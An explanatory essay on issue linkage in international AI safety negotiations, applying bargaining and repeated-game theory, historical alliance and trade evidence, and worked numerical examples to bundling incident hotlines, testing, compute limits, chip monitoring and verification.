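# Linkage and issue-bundling in multilateral AI safety agreements

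## What is issue linkage, and what would an AI safety agreement bundle?

Issue linkage means making the outcome on one issue depend on the outcome on another. For example, two governments that both fear accidents with advanced AI can set up a hotline now to warn each other when one of their systems does something dangerous. One of them can instead link issues by refusing to sign the hotline agreement until the other also accepts pre-release testing of new AI models and a deal on exports of the specialised chips that train them. States linked issues in alliance treaties and trade rounds long before anyone negotiated over AI, and economists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about when linkage helps.

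Neither agreeing on a hotline now nor bundling it with other issues is clearly better. A hotline that opens this year protects both sides during the months or years that a larger negotiation would take. But a government that signs at once gives up the chance to trade its signature for something else, which would be useful if the other side wanted the hotline more. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the presidents of the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish a communication channel for AI incidents without first settling testing or chips.

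### The basic terms

A package, or bundle, is a set of commitments that a state must accept or reject together. The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiation that created the World Trade Organization, produced a very large one. According to Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, the negotiators decided at the outset that members had to accept most of the agreements as a whole. A government that wanted lower tariffs therefore also had to accept rules on intellectual property and foreign investment.

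Unbundling is the reverse tactic of taking one commitment out of a package and settling it separately, as with the hotline. Negotiators can use either tactic at any point in the talks. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) found that adding or subtracting issues can benefit all parties, and can also give a one-sided gain to whoever has the power to change the agenda. *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014) likewise treats the agenda as something states keep changing to shift the outcome in their favor. A government's proposal to "start with the easy things" is therefore a bargaining move, even if the government also believes in it.

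A party's walk-away value is what it gets if there is no deal, and so the least it will accept. In talks about limits on AI training, a government has a high walk-away value if it expects its own laboratories to win an unregulated race, and a lower one if it expects to lose or fears that the race will end in disaster for everybody. A state offered a package compares the whole bundle with no deal, so it may accept a clause that it would have refused as a separate agreement.

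A side payment is something of value from outside the issue under discussion that one party gives another in return for its agreement. Money would be the simplest kind. Conconi observes that governments could in principle pay each other cash for concessions but rarely do, and that two countries can affect each other in only a limited number of ways, which narrows what they can trade. Much issue linkage is therefore barter, in which a state that cannot pay cash for a safety commitment offers a tariff cut, a technology licence or a security guarantee.

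### Three forms of linkage

Political scientists often define issue linkage narrowly. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) defines it as "the simultaneous negotiation of multiple issues for joint settlement". This definition covers negotiation, but not what happens after a state cheats or when a state declines to negotiate. In a 2016 survey, which Conconi summarises, the economist Giovanni Maggi gives a broader account with three forms of linkage.

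Negotiation linkage means bargaining over several issues at once so that the parties can trade concessions across them. In a single AI agreement, the United States might ease its chip export controls in exchange for China accepting safety tests for its most capable models.

Enforcement linkage means punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. If inspectors discovered a secret training run above an agreed limit, the other parties might suspend tariff cuts they had granted the violator.

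Participation linkage means using benefits or penalties on one issue to induce states to join an agreement on another. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed this for AI. In their scheme, as described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), an international organisation would certify that states comply with safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

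A single policy can contain more than one form of linkage. The European Union charges lower tariffs on goods from many developing countries. Conconi explains that vulnerable countries can earn further cuts by ratifying conventions on human rights, labour rights and the environment and accepting monitoring, which is participation linkage. The EU can also withdraw the lower tariffs from a country that violates the conventions on forced labour, which is enforcement linkage. Each form solves a different problem, so arranging one does not provide the others. A government that offers access to chips in exchange for the hotline has used only negotiation linkage. Unless the agreement adds a penalty, the other side can take the chips and then stay silent about its next serious accident.

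### Issues that affect each other, and issues tied for leverage

Some issues are linked whether or not diplomats mention it, because a decision on one changes what is at stake in the other. In a model of trade and pollution by Brian Copeland that Conconi reviews, a country that exports pollution-intensive goods will pollute more once trade is free, which strengthens its bargaining position in later talks about pollution. Such a country wants to settle trade first, while countries that import those goods want to settle both issues together.

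Other issues have no such connection until a negotiator makes one. Between 1969 and 1972, President Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) describes how Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, secured those limits by tying them to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces still occupied. Textile quotas had no bearing on who should govern Okinawa, but Japan wanted the territory back and the United States controlled it.

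Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, calls these two cases substantive linkage and tactical linkage, and credits Kenneth Oye with discussing them. In a later passage quoted in Leebron's *Linkages* (2002), Oye says that most linkers try to construct a connection, while one kind only points to "an already existing connection between issues". Tactical linkage can also serve purposes other than putting pressure on an opponent. Haas cites Robert Rothstein's view that developing countries tied many commodities together in one UN price-stabilisation programme mainly to keep their own very mixed coalition from splitting.

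Scholars disagree about how much the distinction matters. Musgrave criticises earlier theorists for presuming that a link can hold only between intrinsically connected issues, and the Okinawa bargain is good evidence against that presumption. It is weaker evidence about linkage between rivals, because Musgrave's theory assumes a hierarchy in which a superior state can give a dependent ally something close to an ultimatum, and China is not a dependent ally of the United States. Nixon and Kissinger also had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, where they faced a similar textile problem, but they refused to use it to get a textile deal.

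Oye also distinguished exchange from extortion. As Leebron explains it, linkage is extortion when the party insisting on it would gain from cooperating on the first issue no matter what the other side did on the second. A government that wants an incident hotline for its own safety, but withholds it to get a better deal on chips, would be using linkage as extortion in this sense. Leebron doubts that the distinction is sharp, because the two sides also have to divide the gains from any deal, and because whether a linkage is extortion depends on where they start and what they want. The label probably matters less than the practical problem that the other side, if it knows the government needs the hotline, can wait for it to give in.

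Negotiators may link chip exports to another issue because the two are related or only to gain leverage. Exports of advanced chips change how much computing power a country has, so they bear directly on any agreement to limit AI training. A country that has already secured its supply loses less if talks on limits then fail. Chip exports have little to do with a hotline, so a negotiator who links those two is using leverage.

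### What an AI agreement could contain

Seven commitments recur in the proposals and in the talks between governments. They differ a great deal in what they ask of a state.

- Incident notification asks a government to tell others quickly when one of its AI systems causes or nearly causes serious harm. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned US-China channel in these terms in November 2026, in a speech covered by Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The hard part is admitting an embarrassing failure to a rival. It also matters what counts as an incident: an investor whom The Straits Times quotes asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

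- Pre-release testing asks a state to make its developers check new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, before the public can use them. In a mild version governments only compare testing methods. In a demanding one, a bad result stops the release. Scholefield and colleagues point out that national testing institutes would probably have to accept each other's results, because the most intrusive tests may be possible only in the country where the developer is based.

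- Security of model weights asks a state to make developers guard the numbers that a trained model consists of, along with source code and training data. A thief who obtains the weights can strip out the safety filters and retrain the model for other purposes.

- A compute limit caps the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. It asks the most of the leading states, because it restrains the thing they are competing over.

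- Chip monitoring asks a state to know, and to let others know, where its AI chips are. In the registry that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines, owners and data-centre operators report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states begin tracking chips before any agreement exists.

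- Human control of nuclear weapons asks a state to keep the decision to use them in human hands. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this principle in November 2024. It costs a government little that it wants, but an outsider can hardly check it, since checking would mean looking inside the command systems that nuclear states hide most carefully.

- Sharing of benefits asks the leading states to give others a part of what AI produces, for instance through access to markets or technology. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal that makes this a goal of the treaty in its own right and another that recommends it as an inducement to join. In the second role it is a side payment.

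Proposals can include the same commitment in name but differ widely on its content, and compute limits are the clearest example. Most proposals count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and regulate models above some total. According to figures collected by Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, so the strictest threshold is ten thousand times lower than the loosest. The proposals also differ on what happens above the threshold. Some would require only oversight. Others would allow training above a second threshold only in a joint international laboratory, and Bilge would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

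States that agree on a compute limit would also have to keep renegotiating it. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least annually to revise the limit, and researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months.

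Testing has a different weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has stated that such evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A state that gives up something valuable for a rival's promise to test therefore gets information about risk rather than proof of safety, and should decide how much to concede on that basis.

Several of the seven items depend on each other. Nobody can verify a compute limit without chip monitoring, so separating the two leaves little of value to either government. Intrusive testing similarly depends on security, because examiners who can look inside a model have access to much of what a spy would want. Incident notification and human control of nuclear weapons work without the others, so they are the natural candidates for early settlement, but a government can also hold them back without damaging the rest of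 a package. Benefit sharing is the most flexible item, since negotiators can attach it to almost anything.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding multilateral agreement limits frontier AI development, the training of the most capable models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, sets no cap on training. The United States and China have a government dialogue, announced in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and the incident channel agreed in September. They also reached an informal understanding in November. Bessent reports that both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation begins (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government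 has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead gives the president more room to approve such discussions, but considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

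## Why can a package succeed where separate deals fail?

A package can succeed where separate deals fail because states value the same commitment differently. A government can accept a small loss on one commitment in exchange for a larger gain on another.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to argue that linkage can benefit both sides, and so let states conclude agreements that they would otherwise miss. Most well-known linkage proposals at the time seemed to come from countries that were strong in one area and wanted to use that strength in others. Willett (1980), in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, stated more exactly that linkage helps when the losers on one issue are the winners on the other and the winners cannot simply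 pay the losers.

### An example with three states

Suppose states A and B are discussing pre-release testing and the security of model weights. The invented numbers in parentheses show how much better or worse off each state would be than with no deal. A has the leading developers, so testing would delay its products (-2), while B fears what those products could do and would gain from testing (+5). A also has the models most worth stealing, so it would gain from a security agreement (+6), while B would have to pay for protections it needs less (-3).

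A refuses a deal on testing alone, and B refuses a deal on security alone. Together the two commitments give A +4 and B +2, so both states sign.

Cash payments could have achieved the same result. B gains 5 from testing and A loses only 2, so B could pay A anything between 2 and 5 to accept it. Likewise, A could pay B between 3 and 6 to accept security. In the package, each commitment replaces the payment for the other.

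Suppose the agreement also needs the consent of state C, which values testing at +1 and security at -2. The package is worth -1 to C, so C vetoes it. The negotiators can gain C's consent by adding a benefit-sharing clause worth -1 to A, 0 to B and +3 to C.

| Commitment | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | -2 | +5 | +1 |
| Weight security | +6 | -3 | -2 |
| Both together | +4 | +2 | -1 |
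| Benefit sharing | -1 | 0 | +3 |
| All three | +3 | +2 | +2 |

The third clause makes the deal possible, but only A gives something up for it. A would get +4 from an agreement without C, so it has reason to ask whether C's consent is necessary.

James Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic* examines more generally what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. Its central idea is the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create such a zone, as security did for A and B, or enlarge an existing one, as a hotline worth +1 to everybody would. It can also shrink or destroy the zone. If B insisted on adding a compute limit worth -4 to A and +1 to each of the others, A's total would fall from +3 to -1 and the whole agreement would collapse, including the parts that all three wanted. Removing the limit would restore the agreement.

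A chip registry could give B the kind of one-sided gain that Sebenius described. Suppose B demands a registry worth -2 to A, +2 to B and nothing to C. The whole package is then worth +1 to A, +4 to B and +2 to C. A still does better by signing than by leaving, so B can get the registry included if it has the power to insist.

The example adds up the values as if the commitments were independent, but without an agreement on security, A would probably lose more than 2 from testing that gives examiners access to a model. The example also assumes that the governments know each other's numbers, but in real talks each has reasons to misstate its own.

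### Bundled, parallel and one-at-a-time bargaining

Game theorists have compared packages with the alternatives under stricter assumptions. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011), written by computer scientists interested in software that negotiates, examines three procedures. Two parties can bargain over all issues as one bundle, bargain over them at the same time but separately, or settle them one after another.

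In the model, each issue is a "pie" of size 1, and two parties take turns making offers on how to divide it. Every round of delay shrinks a pie to a fraction δ of its previous size, and if the parties miss the deadline, both get nothing. Each party's total benefit is the sum of what it gets from each issue.

The deadline strongly affects who gets what. With only one round, the party that makes the offer can keep the entire pie, because the other gains nothing by refusing. With two rounds, the second party can wait and take the whole pie once it has shrunk to δ, so the first must offer it δ immediately and keeps 1 − δ. With three rounds, the first party keeps 1 − δ + δ², and the pattern continues. When δ is 0.9, the first party's share is 1 with one round, 0.1 with two and 0.91 with three. The party due to make the last offer has most of the power, even though the two settle in the first round.

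Bundling helps because each party can give up ground on an issue it values less in return for gains on one it values more. For example, one party might value the first of two issues at 3 and the second at 1, while the other party has the opposite preferences. Splitting each issue equally would give both parties 2, while letting each party have all of the issue it values more would give both 3.

Fatima and colleagues found that the package was the best procedure for each party in all five settings they studied, including those where the parties were uncertain about each other's preferences and those where the issues affected one another. Only the package always produced a deal in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse. It was also no slower than parallel bargaining. When the parties had full information, both procedures ended in the first round, while sequential bargaining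 took one more round for each additional group of issues.

This is a strong result, but the model's assumptions limit how far it supports treaty packages. Both parties can gain something from every pie, so separate deals never fail in this model, and bundling only improves an already good outcome. There is also no third party who could veto the bundle. Most importantly, a package takes no more rounds to agree than separate talks held in parallel. Fatima and colleagues find that working out the best package can take more computation, but their model does not count computing time as delay. A delegation that had to consult several ministries about every trade would lose time.

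### How a second issue makes claims more believable

Packages may also help governments learn what the other side really wants. Robert Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) models this for cases where a state loses nothing just by making a false claim. Trager mostly describes one state threatening another with war, but the model also fits a state deciding whether to accept the other side's offer or leave without an agreement.

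In this model, talk achieves nothing when there is only one issue. Every state wants a concession, so every state would call the issue vital, and the other side would learn nothing from the claim. With two issues, a state has to choose what to claim, because calling both vital may win both but may also lead the other side to refuse everything.

Trager gives a numerical example. The state making demands gets 50 if it wins both issues and 20 if the talks collapse. It loses 35 if it fails to win an issue that is important to it, and 5 if the issue is unimportant. Each issue has a 60% chance of being important to each side. Suppose only testing is important to the state. If it admits this, the other side concedes testing and keeps the second issue, and the state gets 45. If it instead claims that both issues are vital, the other side concedes both 64% of the time and nothing 36% of the time,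 in which case the talks collapse. Bluffing therefore gets the state an average of 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2, which is less than the 45 it gets by telling the truth.

Claims that both issues are vital also become more informative. States that care about only one issue no longer make this claim, so the other side's estimate of the probability that both issues really matter to the state making it rises from 36% to 69%. Some of the claims are still bluffs, because states that care about neither issue also make them.

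President Kennedy seems to have used this kind of reasoning with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at Vienna in 1961. "We are not now talking about Laos," Kennedy said, conceding that Laos mattered less so that he would be more convincing about Berlin. In AI talks, a government would send a similar message by dropping its demand for a compute limit but keeping its demand for testing.

Trager sets out the method's limits. There is no equilibrium in which every type of state tells the truth, and bluffing becomes more attractive when the other side looks likely to give way. In one version of the model, conflict initially becomes less likely as the chance that the target would yield on the first issue rises. Past a certain point, however, honest signalling breaks down and the probability of conflict jumps from below 40% to above 60%. The model also assumes that the importance of one issue to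 a state is independent of the importance of the other. If two issues are very similar, as testing and weight security may be, giving way on one could suggest that a state would give way on the other too.

The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that an offer to link issues can look like weakness. Trager shows how such a belief can sustain itself. If each side expects the other to read compromise as weakness, neither offers one, and neither finds out that the belief was wrong. Whether linkage works therefore depends heavily on what the negotiators already think of each other, and it may also depend on which issues they choose. Heather Elko McKibben analysed two players bargaining over two issues and concluded that they are more likely to reveal their interests truthfully when their gains and losses on the two issues offset each other more. A's and B's gains and losses offset each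 other in this way in the example above.

### What alliance negotiations show

The best statistical evidence on whether linkage produces agreements comes from military alliances. Researchers had mostly collected signed treaties, so they could not see cases where a state offered linkage and the talks still failed. Poast searched published diplomatic histories for failed alliance talks and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. The dataset covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, of which 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. In one failure, in 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused Britain's request to open them to trade in return.

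Poast then used matching, a method that pairs each negotiation in which somebody offered trade cooperation with a similar one in which nobody did. The paired negotiations were similar in ways that might themselves affect success, such as the size of the armies, the number of states at the table and whether a crisis was under way. The difference in success rates between the two groups is the estimated effect of the offer. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast's doctoral dissertation, estimates that an economic offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945.

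A later article with the same main title, *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013), gives two reasons to be careful with the estimate of 36 percentage points. The first is that historians may have left out some offers made in talks that failed, in which case linkage failed more often than the data suggest. Allowing for such gaps, Poast puts the largest possible effect at 23 percentage points, so the higher estimate holds only if the histories are close to complete.

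The second is that the result reverses in the earlier period. Between 1815 and 1859, trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast had expected them to be of little use then, because European governments did not yet value free trade much. Britain and France signed the first major free-trade treaty between European powers only in 1860. But Poast warns that this sample is very small, and the whole dataset contains just twelve trade offers, so the estimates for both periods rest on a handful of cases. I would take from them the modest lesson that an added issue helps only when the other side wants it.

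Poast argues that alliances are a hard test for linkage because states were bargaining over their survival, and that linkage should therefore work in many other negotiations. The stakes were high, but states that discuss an alliance already want to cooperate, usually against somebody else, and each benefits if the other grows stronger. A trade concession that enriches an ally also makes it more useful, whereas the same concession to a rival could help fund the competition that a treaty was supposed to restrain.

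The data also cover only states that had already decided to talk. Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Roundtable XII-7* about Poast's later book on alliance negotiations, which explains why some talks succeed but not why they start. In the book, success depends on whether the states have compatible war plans and whether they have attractive alternatives to the alliance. The United States and China have no common war plan to agree on. The alliance evidence supports linkage as a way to close a deal between states that already want one, but it gives little reason to think that a trade offer would persuade a reluctant rival to accept limits on its AI.

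### Winning support at home

A government also has to get a package accepted in its own country. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as two games that leaders play at once, one with foreign governments and the other with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Leaders need a deal that both groups will accept.

Putnam's opening case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise to the world level. Each policy already had supporters in the country that was to adopt it, but they had been losing the argument. The package let them point to what other countries would do in return.

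Musgrave turned this idea into a model in which a president needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government. Each of two policies lies on a scale from 0, which the foreign government wants, to 1, which Congress wants, and the president wants both at 0.5. The first policy currently stands at 0.75 and the second at 0.25. Congress blocks any reduction in the first, and the foreign government blocks any increase in the second, so the president can change neither separately. Moving both to 0.5 together gives the president exactly what he wants and also benefits the other two. The straight-line distance across the two scales from policy to each one's ideal falls from about 0.79 to about 0.71, so both accept out of self-interest.

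Trade talks offer some support. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over agriculture, where farm lobbies usually resist opening markets. Davis argues that linking agriculture to other issues weakens this resistance, because industries that hope to gain on those issues have a reason to oppose the farm lobbies. Greater linkage was associated with greater liberalisation. Poast objects that Davis inferred linkage from the institution where the talks took place and did not observe actual offers. This makes it harder to separate the effect of linkage from other effects of the institution.

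Adding an issue to a package can lose domestic support as well as win it. A legislature that would approve an incident hotline by itself may reject a treaty that also loosens chip export controls, because that treaty faces the opponents of both measures. Governments seem to consider this when they choose what to offer. *Linkage Diplomacy*, a study of the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923, concludes that governments are more likely to offer economic benefits in areas where this will not harm the ruling party's key interests. Domestic opposition may therefore keep leaders from offering the concession that a foreign rival wants most.

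### What each added issue costs

Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Tollison and Willett, and also Sebenius, made the case for linkage but stressed that it makes negotiating more expensive. Two commitments give negotiators one pair to trade against each other, while the seven that recur in AI proposals give them 21 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. Talks take longer as a result, and the delay can weaken an AI agreement, since a compute limit that was strict when the delegates chose it may be loose by the time they sign.

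Each added issue also brings in more people who can block the deal. A treaty on testing alone might need approval only from technology and security ministries, while one that includes chips and market access also needs the trade ministry and the legislators who oversee it. Other states whose interests the new issue affects may demand a seat, as C did, a problem that became severe in the law of the sea talks. Willett therefore treats international cooperation as a scarce resource and favours taking up issues roughly in order of their expected benefit relative to the effort they require, often among the few states they affect most. But Willett makes an exception for issues that depend on each other or have offsetting winners and losers, because taking these strictly in order would miss good deals.

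Only 20 of the 308 alliance negotiations included an offer of trade or aid, and Poast infers from this rarity that such offers have downsides for the governments that make them. They can be unpopular at home, and officials then have to make sure the country complies with the additional terms.

Linkage can also harm the state it targets. A state can introduce a new issue as a threat, which lowers what the other side gets if it walks away. In the example, A refuses a deal on testing alone because it would lose 2. If B threatens to cut off exports worth 3 to A unless A agrees to testing, A signs, because losing 2 is better than losing 3. B gets its testing agreement without giving A anything in return, and A ends up worse off than if the talks had never begun. A also has good reason to abandon the commitment as soon as it finds another supplier.

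## When does tying commitments together make states keep them?

No court can force a government to keep an AI agreement, so an agreement lasts only as long as each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. A state that cheats gains immediately, but it loses the later benefits of cooperation once the other side finds out and stops cooperating. Enforcement linkage makes cheating less attractive, because a state that breaches its commitments on one issue also loses cooperation on another. But it also gives a state that has decided to cheat a reason to cheat on everything at once.

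### The basic condition

Suppose two states each gain c per year from cooperating, compared with having no agreement. A state that cheats gets t in that year and nothing afterwards, because the other side never cooperates again. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. Permanent cooperation is therefore worth c + cd + cd² and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). The state keeps its promise if

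c/(1 − d) ≥ t.

A government can have a low discount factor, d, without being impatient. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) includes in the discount factor the probability that the relationship will continue for another period. A government that expects one side to win the AI race within a few years has less future cooperation to lose, so the threat of losing it deters that government less.

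Suppose a compute limit brings each state 2 a year, a technology-sharing agreement brings each state 4 a year, and cheating on either brings 5. If the states tie the two together, a breach of either ends both.

| Commitment | Yearly gain (c) | Gain from cheating (t) | Lowest d at which states comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Technology sharing alone | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
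| Both, tied together | 6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Two commitments like the compute limit, tied together | 4 | 10 | 0.6 |

At d = 0.5, states don't keep the compute limit on its own, because keeping it is worth 4 and cheating brings 5. They do keep a technology-sharing commitment, which is worth 8 when cheating brings 5. When the two are tied together, the surplus of 3 from technology sharing more than covers the compute limit's shortfall of 1. Keeping both is worth 12 and cheating on both brings 10, so states keep both commitments.

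At d = 0.3, tying the same two commitments together does harm. Technology sharing is worth about 5.7 and would hold by itself, but the pair is worth only about 8.6, which is too little to sustain both. States that insist on both or neither therefore lose the technology sharing they could have kept.

Limão proves that governments never lose from having the option to punish across issues. Governments with that option can still choose to cooperate on technology sharing alone. They lose at d = 0.3 only if they have ruled that choice out, so the loss is consistent with Limão's proof.

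The last row of the table illustrates a result from research on price-fixing. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when firms that meet in several markets find it easier to collude. Conconi restates its "irrelevance result" for governments. If the governments are alike, the issues are alike and the benefits simply add up, linkage changes nothing, because it doubles the temptation to cheat along with the punishment.

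Linkage can help when the issues matter differently to each country. Suppose state A gains 1 a year from a testing agreement and 4 from a security agreement, state B gains 4 and 1, and cheating on either brings a one-time gain of 5. Each agreement alone requires a discount factor d of at least 0.8, because the state that gains only 1 must also want to comply. Tied together, the agreements bring each state 5 a year, compared with a one-time gain of 10 from cheating on both, so a d of 0.5 is enough. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, describes this as trading cooperation on some issues for cooperation on others. The trade helps enforce agreements, much as bargains between winners and losers make packages attractive to negotiators.

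### Moving enforcement power and creating it

In the example at d = 0.5, linkage makes the compute limit enforceable without weakening technology sharing. Limão shows that this is less likely when governments can adjust each policy by degrees, as they can with tariffs and pollution taxes. They have often already pushed each policy about as far as they can enforce it, so strengthening one means relaxing the other. If tariffs are the easier policy to enforce, linkage leads to stricter environmental rules and higher tariffs. Total welfare can still rise, because a very small tariff does almost no damage and frees enforcement power for a policy that needs it more. But consumers of imported goods pay more and may oppose the deal.

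This trade-off applies when the issues are independent, like car tariffs and whaling rules. Linkage can strengthen both commitments if cheating on both at once brings a state less than the sum of the gains from cheating on each alone. Suppose cheating on the two identical commitments in the table brings 8 in total instead of 10. The lowest d at which states comply then falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

Spagnolo finds that linkage helps states keep commitments when the issues are substitutes in a government's objectives, meaning that success on one makes success on the other less valuable. Linkage then also makes punishment harsher, because losing both benefits together hurts more than the sum of losing each alone. In AI, a compute limit and a ban on stealing models might be substitutes, because a government that has stolen its rival's best model has less need for a secret training run.

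Limão finds the same effect for policies he calls strategic complements. The label is confusing, but the result is consistent with Spagnolo's. In Limão's model, cheating means raising a tariff while lowering a pollution tax. A higher car tariff increases domestic car production and therefore pollution, which makes a low pollution tax less attractive. The effect holds only if pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and the industries that compete with imports are not too powerful.

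When issues are complements in Spagnolo's sense, cheating on both at once brings more than the sum of cheating on each alone. A compute limit and a chip registry are probably complements, since a state with unregistered chips can hide a forbidden training run. If cheating on the two identical commitments brings 12, states comply only when d is at least about 0.67. Keeping the agreements separate does not help, because a government can still break both on the same day.

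Spagnolo identifies an exception when a government hands each issue to an independent agency, as many do with monetary policy. The agencies may be unable to coordinate a breach of both commitments, in which case the requirement falls back to 0.6. Linkage then does harm if it brings both issues back under central control. This seems unlikely with AI, because a government that wanted a secret training run would probably direct the relevant agencies itself.

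Linkage can also fail when both policies address the same problem between countries. Ederington (2002), in *Trade and Domestic Policy Linkage in International Agreements*, argues that the benefits of linkage may be lower than people commonly think. As Conconi explains, Ederington studied a case where pollution stays within each country and governments affect each other only through the prices of traded goods. In that case, linking environmental rules to trade adds nothing if the punishment for cheating is a permanent return to uncooperative policies. AI negotiators should therefore ask whether a proposed second commitment gives the other side something new to lose.

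Laboratory evidence on linkage is mixed. In *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), participants each played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Some played both games with the same partner, while others had a different partner for each. Laferrière and colleagues calculate that cooperation requires a discount factor, the weight players give to the next round, of at least 0.11 in the easy game, 0.52 in the hard game and 0.38 when the same partner plays both. The 50% chance of another round implies a discount factor of 0.5, so theory predicts that a shared partner makes cooperation possible in the hard game.

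Playing both games with the same partner did not raise overall cooperation. Participants often linked the games, which made them more likely to cooperate in both and less likely to cooperate in only one, as Montez, Laferrière and colleagues report in the working-paper version. The pooling example has the same pattern, with a gain at d = 0.5 and a loss at d = 0.3. Governments have more time and advice than laboratory participants, but also more issues to disagree on.

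### Secret violations

We have assumed so far that cheating is always detected. In practice, a breach of technology sharing would be obvious as soon as one side cut off access, but a secret training run might go unnoticed.

In the earlier example with tied commitments and d = 0.5, a state that exceeds the compute limit for one year gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3. If the other state finds out, the cheater loses the future benefits of both commitments, which are worth 6 from the following year onwards. This threat deters cheating only if the chance of discovery is at least 50%. Below that, the state does better by cheating, and each discovered violation also ends the technology sharing that both states would otherwise have kept.

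Verification therefore matters even more to a package than to a separate deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that better algorithms may let developers build capable systems in ways that are harder to monitor, although frontier development may still need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to watch. Many of the best technical tools for verification are not yet feasible, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Inspections can also reduce the temptation to break an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much a state improves its chance of winning the race by being the first to break it, and that good verification makes a large lead harder to build.

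In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses illustrative payoffs to model a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, but 1.0 if it does. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would take 12 months to catch up with the leader. A 32% chance of detecting the violation within those 12 months is enough to deter it, because the follower's average payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under the 2.5 it gets if both pause.

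This deters cheating but gives little protection, since a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The window also shrinks, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a secret programme launched later catches up faster. After 24 months the window is down to 5.7 months, and inspectors have to work about twice as intensively to have the same chance of finding a violation in time. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together and will not spend more than that on monitoring. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

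Gan also tests adding a second commitment. If both countries agree to do the same amount of safety research during the pause, and can verify it, the pause becomes safer and its value to each country rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating does not become more attractive, because the research commitment ends when the pause ends. The agreement then lasts 25.5 months. This is a good model for an AI package, because the added commitment makes keeping the original one more valuable.

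### False alarms and disputed accusations

Inspectors can also suspect a violation that never happened. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) gives an example with two markets, each with a one in four chance of a slump that firms cannot distinguish from secret price-cutting. If no firm cheats and each slump ends cooperation only in its own market, cooperation survives in both markets with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If a slump in either market ends cooperation in both, the probability that it survives in neither rises to 7/16.

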